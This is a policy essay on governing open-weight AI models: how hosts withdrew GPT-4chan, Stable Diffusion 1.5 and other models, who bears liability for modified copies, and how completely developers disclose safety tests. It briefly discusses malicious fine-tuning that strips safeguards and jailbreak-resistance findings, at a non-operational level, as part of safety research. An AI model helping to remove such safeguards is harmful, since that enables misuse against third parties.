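Gorwa and Veale distinguish three ways for a host to judge a model: by the use its maker intended, by misuse that has happened, or by likely misuse. The choice matters most for general-purpose models. If intent were the test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could stay online, since Runway didn't design it for abuse. If documented misuse were enough, the host would have to remove it. If likely misuse were enough, hosts might have to remove almost every capable image model, including those that artists and researchers use.

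GitHub's rule is mainly about intent, though a project's likelihood of furthering a forbidden use also counts. Hugging Face mixes all three approaches. Intent is the easiest for a host to judge because uploaders often state it in the title or description. Someone who adapts a model can get around a test of intent by giving the model a harmless name.

Broad rules can also let a platform remove content for poor reasons. Hugging Face's 2023 list included content that breaks an applicable licence, which gives the licence's author some influence over what stays online. Gorwa and Veale discuss the removal of two models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice as a case of licence enforcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* highlights that the platform treated models of the two presidents differently. A platform that has to explain such a difference needs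 consistent rules as well as the power to remove models.

A platform may not enforce its rules everywhere. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* found dozens of models on Hugging Face that were explicitly made for pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the platform's policy. Some had plain file names, so a simple search could have found them.

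### Four withdrawals

In each of the following cases, people could still get the model after its withdrawal.

| Model | Withdrawal | What happened to copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face disabled access in June 2022 | More than 1,400 downloads came first, and people offered copies elsewhere |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | It disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face around the end of August 2024 | Civitai kept it, and someone uploaded it to Hugging Face again |
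| Image models of real people | Civitai banned them in May 2025 | Users moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice-Large | Microsoft withdrew it in September 2025 | A user had saved the weights the day before |

The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the language model GPT-4chan on posts from a message board known for hate speech. He published it on Hugging Face on 3 June 2022, after bots running the model posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. It first let the model stay if the page carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't try the model there. It then restricted downloads, using a feature it had rushed to finish, and soon disabled access completely, according to The Gradient (2022). Each step was reasonable by itself, but people kept downloading the model while the company decided.

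Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed from Hugging Face shortly after IEEE Spectrum's writers asked several companies why it was still available, and the writers think their questions led to the removal. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not reply. By 7 September, a community account had put the model back on Hugging Face. Its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, labels the model "deprecated" and shows 2.36 million downloads. The original had more than that in a month, but newer models may explain the difference.

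Civitai, a platform for sharing AI image models, banned models that generate images of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Users had already begun organising on Discord to save the models, and the effort grew quickly after the announcement. A warning period is fair to uploaders who have done nothing wrong, but it also gives others time to make copies.

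Events moved faster in the VibeVoice case. Microsoft (2025) published this speech generator on 25 August and removed its code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. According to the documentation of a later copy, *vibevoice-models*, the largest version comes from an upload on 4 September. Microsoft had used the MIT licence, so sharing the copy was generally lawful. The copy also keeps Microsoft's protections, according to its documentation, including a hidden watermark and an audible statement that AI generated the speech. If so, those protections remained after Microsoft lost control of the files, though someone could still try to remove them.

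Withdrawal may still be useful despite these four cases, which all involved popular or notorious models that people had a strong reason to save. An obscure derivative might disappear for good when its only host removes it, and its removal would go unreported. Withdrawal also deters casual users, who may not search for another copy. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse fell after any of these removals, so their benefit remains uncertain.

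### Should hosts check models before upload?

The strongest reason to check a model before release is that copies spread within days. Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he released GPT-4chan, but the feature for restricting access wasn't ready. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. A short delay would have inconvenienced researchers very little, and it could have prevented the first 1,400 downloads.

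Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, so having a person review each one is impractical. At half an hour per model, the review would take over a million hours, or a year's work for nearly 600 people. Every update would need another review. Small projects would wait longest if the host gave priority to large companies.

A reviewer who reads only the documentation can miss a dangerous model, because the uploader may leave out its purpose. Testing the model itself takes much longer, but some checks are easy to automate. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code and shows people the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. These scans can find a virus hidden in a model's files, but they can't detect whether the model is good at writing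 viruses.

The Partnership on AI suggests checks before upload only for models that meet specific criteria, and wants hosts to publish those criteria. This seems to be the best compromise. A host could review very capable models and image models that name a real person, while publishing most others immediately. It could also publish a new model but keep it out of search results until an automated check finishes. That would slow the spread of a dangerous model without stopping a student from sharing her work with a colleague.

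Hosts mostly make these choices themselves. The EU's heaviest duties for online platforms start at 45 million monthly EU users, and GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, including applying their own terms proportionately. Gorwa and Veale argue that user numbers are a poor measure for these platforms, because a few thousand developers who download a model can affect millions of people through their products.

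### When a published model enters the red zone

A model can cross a red line after release, perhaps because testers find an ability they had missed or because new software makes the same weights more capable. The developer can no longer suspend the release, so Tse and colleagues advise shifting to "ecosystem-level responses". They treat hosts and companies that run the model as the main places left to check users' identities and monitor use, and recommend that the parties share incident-response systems.

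This advice is sound, but most of the work still has to be planned, including who may declare a published model unacceptable, whom the developer should tell first, and how quickly hosts should act. A developer could settle much of this before release by choosing who makes the decision, writing down the criteria and agreeing on emergency contacts with the main hosts.

If a developer announces the danger before hosts can act, people may rush to save the model, as they did when Civitai announced its ban. The developer should usually tell hosts and likely targets privately, give them a few days at most, and then publish the warning. Waiting longer would leave careful users running a model that the developer knows is dangerous.

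Rival developers and hosts may disagree with a decision to remove a model. A company could exaggerate the danger of its old free model to move customers to its new paid one. Hosts should therefore be able to see the evidence before they remove a model that many people depend on.

### Who should answer for a changed copy?

Nobody accepted responsibility for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI said it had not released or maintained that version, although it had paid for the computing power used to train it. Runway did not comment. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it had no knowledge of the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question with four possible answers, and there is an argument for each.

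Some blame the user because a model is a tool, as one person argued when Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan. Someone who uses a model to make a sexual image of a classmate chooses to do it, and would also be responsible if he had used Photoshop. But this argument doesn't address accidents, such as when a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice to a patient, who is its user but has done nothing wrong.

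Someone who adapts a model may have made the harm much easier to cause. Kilcher argued that nobody had shown any concrete harm from GPT-4chan and that people could do the same things with existing models. The Gradient compares this defense to publishing a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that no one has yet been hurt. The comparison is persuasive for a model tuned to produce abuse, since the adapter did work that many users couldn't do themselves, but less so for an adapter who improves a model's general abilities and has no reason to expect a particular crime. Many adapters are also anonymous or have no money to compensate a victim.

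Developers usually have more money than the people who modify their models, and only developers can decide whether to publish the original weights. If worst-case testing shows that an afternoon of fine-tuning would make a model dangerous, the developer can hardly call that change unforeseeable. Holding developers responsible would give them a reason to test their models and filter their training data. But if they had to pay for every harmful derivative, a university might stop publishing useful models because it could not control how others used them. Large companies could insure themselves more easily, so the rule might also reduce competition.

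Hosts have the most control after release, because they can still remove a public derivative. The three tests that Gorwa and Veale describe correspond to three legal standards, under which a host could be liable for models plainly intended for harm, for misuse it knows about, or for any harm regardless of what it knew. The last standard would encourage hosts to remove any model they had doubts about. Liability based on knowledge seems fairer, provided that a host can't avoid it by ignoring reports.

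Responsibility can also be shared according to what each party knew and could have prevented. For the sexual images, the user and whoever adapted the model would bear most of it. The host would become responsible if it left the model online after a clear report, and the developer if it had neglected reasonable precautions, such as removing abuse material from the training data. For the medical chatbot, the company that fine-tuned and sold it would bear most of the responsibility, because it chose the use and could have tested its own version. The company would have a stronger case for sharing that responsibility with the developer if the developer had known that ordinary fine-tuning weakened the safeguards and had warned no one. A court would therefore need to know what the developer had tested before release and what it had told the people who built on its model.

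## What do developers disclose, and how complete is it?

A court deciding whether a developer warned the people who built on its model will look first at what the developer published. A clinic choosing a chatbot relies on some of the same documents long before anything goes wrong. The information each reader needs depends on what they are deciding and when.

| When | What a developer can publish | Who needs it | For what decision |
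| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Safety framework, test plan | Governments, outside researchers, hosts | Whether the planned tests are adequate or to ask for more |
| With the weights | Model card, test results, known limits, permitted uses | Adapters, application builders, hosts | Whether to use or host the model, and what to retest |
| After release | Incidents, figures on use, corrections | Anyone running the model, likely targets such as banks, regulators | Whether to update or drop the model, and which defences to strengthen |

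The main document developers publish is the model card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces it to a proposal for a short document to accompany a trained model, describing its intended use, the data used to evaluate it and ethical considerations. Developers of the most capable models now publish much longer documents, in which they must also explain the risks.

An open-weight developer depends heavily on its model card to inform users, because it may never hear from most of them. The company behind the weakened medical chatbot could have learned from one sentence in the model card that the model refused fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 17% named insufficient documentation as a challenge with open models, and 18% had difficulty evaluating or comparing them. The most common complaint was the cost of computing,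 at 27%.

Test results also have to apply to the file that people download. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, records whether a company released the version it had tested. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.5, while Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and described the changes. An open-weight developer can make it easier to check that the tested and released files match by publishing the results with a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.

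### What came with recent releases

The table compares seven releases from six developers. For the 2025 models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, it relies mainly on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored what companies had disclosed. "No" means that a company didn't disclose enough to earn the point, though it may have published something less complete. "None found" means that Dombrowski and colleagues looked for tests with safeguards removed and found none. Blank cells mark points that these assessments don't settle.

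| Release | Dangerous-capability results | Tests without safeguards | Outside review | Channel for reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | At release, for biology and hacking | Yes, including malicious fine-tuning | SecureBio ran some tests | Bug bounty |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | No | None found | No | Bug bounty |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (2025) | No | None found | No | No |
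| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | No | None found | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 (2026) | From Concordia AI, three months after release | By Concordia AI, with filters off but refusals intact | Concordia AI | |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.2 (2026) | From CAISI and AISI | | CAISI and AISI | |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | At launch, for hacking | | AISI, a month after the weights | |

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI earned its point for o3, which is a closed model. A bounty for a hosted service doesn't necessarily cover downloaded weights.

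OpenAI published the most, although gpt-oss is more than a year old. Outside bodies provided much of the risk information on the Chinese models from 2026, but they did so after release, too late for developers who had started adapting the models immediately.

Before releasing the model's weights, Moonshot AI published the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as a launch post rather than a technical report, but praises its frank account of how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out. They may be accurate, but a reader who knew only that the company had reduced the model's hacking skills could easily have underestimated the model, which still matched Claude Mythos 5 in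 AISI's later tests.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more useful to someone deciding whether to build on that model. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards on American reference models did. They seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those on other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warned that people who run the model themselves can still get around the safeguards.

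In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, and Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F each. The grades are for each company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was the closed GPT-5.5, so they don't measure open releases alone. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by then. Z.AI has since co-written one with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek has published a 12-page summary of its policy.

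A company may also test a model without publishing the results. In September 2025, DIGITIMES cited a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks. Experts cited in the article said Chinese companies keep such information private to avoid damaging market confidence, while American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. Chinese companies aren't under legal pressure to publish either. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them.

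### DeepSeek's promised statement

Under its December policy, DeepSeek will state in the model card of each future release which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, according to ChinaTechNews. The company does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models.

DeepSeek could fulfil this promise by writing only that it assessed four risk domains and found the remaining risk acceptable, which would tell someone adapting the model almost nothing. Since DeepSeek's tiers compare a model with its rivals, readers need to know the tier in each domain, which rivals DeepSeek used and when it made the comparison. They also need to know whether the testers removed the model's refusals or only the filters. DeepSeek could publish all of this without giving an attacker much help.

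### The Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues use 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or doesn't. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on the flagship models they had in May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, from public information. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores. Z.AI did not respond to the invitation, and Moonshot was not scored.

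The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, some others had become stricter, and only nine were unchanged. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

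The five developers with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones. But scores varied widely within the open-weight group. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. The table shows the share of indicators that four of these developers satisfied on selected subjects.

| Subject | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | IBM | Average of all 13 |
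| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 37% |
| Use | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 25% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 100% | 43% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed far more than average about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture, though people can learn much of this from the downloaded files. All three disclosed less than average about risks and monitoring, information that isn't in the files.

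IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM may have less reason for secrecy than most. It estimates that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million in total, a small sum for a foundation model, and its customers are businesses that want to know what they are buying. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A high score also doesn't mean that a company's practices are good, because the index measures only whether they are disclosed.

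Even published information can be hard to find. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not written reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed, though it also missed material on eight. A small company adapting a model is unlikely to search as thoroughly, so a developer should link to all its published information from the model card.

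### Safety frameworks against 65 criteria

A safety framework should let outsiders predict what a company will do if a test goes badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

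Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. They could improve most in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices reached 75%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 28%, which suggests that nobody has a good method to copy yet.

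Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a careful company with a vague framework could score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. Their standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But vagueness still matters, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework makes it unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

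### Disclosure after release

All 13 companies in the Transparency Index published a change log for their models, but DeepSeek and Meta did not publish a protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones. This gap can make it difficult for anyone who adapts their models to tell whether a reported flaw affects the version they used.

No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. A developer doesn't have these figures for downloaded copies, but it can say so. On some indicators, Wan and colleagues award a point if a developer explains that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. To show readers what its monitoring leaves out, an open-weight developer could publish figures for its own service, name the hosts that share data with it, and state that it knows nothing about private copies.

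Developers with a hosted service can also describe the abuse they find there. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. An open-weight developer could do the same, provided it makes clear that people with downloaded copies may behave differently. Legally required incident reports go to authorities, so people who adapt a model don't see them unless someone publishes them.

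### Do test details help attackers?

Some test materials are dangerous in themselves. An attacker could learn from a set of weapons-related biology questions with correct answers, and a complete recipe for malicious fine-tuning would save them weeks of trial and error. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have memorized the answers.

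On the other hand, nobody can check a result without knowing how the testers got it. If a developer reports only that its model scored below human experts in biology, that could be true but misleading, because the model may have refused the questions, as the released gpt-oss did on the Gryphon test. A developer could also run ten tests and publish only the three most reassuring results.

Developers probably have reasons for secrecy besides fear of helping attackers. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

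Companies can also disclose more about security than they once did without obvious harm. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed this. The two groups of companies differ, but the eight include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this level of detail reduces security little or not at all.

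Withholding test scores protects even less once the weights are public, because an attacker can run the tests privately. Outside researchers can also run them, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that risks from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in hacking, biology and chemistry rose early in a one-year period and then fell. Withholding the scores therefore mostly hurts model adapters and defenders who can't afford their own tests.

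Published scores can help an attacker choose a model, and published methods can show which attack to try. Developers should therefore usually publish the scores, the safeguards they removed and the resources they used, but withhold the exact training examples and settings. They should delay publishing details of any flaw that others still need time to fix.

### Between secrecy and full publication

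Publishing summaries is one compromise. According to the Future of Life Institute, laws in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the time they deploy a new model, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. In Europe, developers send their reports on models with systemic risk to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice only encourages them to consider publishing some of the contents. A summary can omit the details needed to check a result, so regulators could require developers to list every test they ran and the highest score from each.

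Another compromise is to publish the method but keep the questions private. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions that SecureBio kept private. A trusted organisation that holds such questions can use them to compare several companies' models while keeping them out of training data.

A developer can also let outside reviewers see everything in confidence and publish their conclusions. This works only if the developer can't veto those conclusions. Concordia AI was free to publish its own conclusions when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a similar review of a future top-tier model, the reviewer could read the test logs and the full safety-margin analysis, then state publicly whether the evidence supported the margin, without revealing how to make the model dangerous.

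Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, who might hope for more work from the same company. Open weights make the reviewer's findings easier to check. If a reviewer reports that the model, with its refusals removed and 20 attempts per task, solved fewer than 10% of a set of hacking tasks, another laboratory can download the weights and try to reproduce the result. It can't do that if the reviewer writes only that the margin was adequate.
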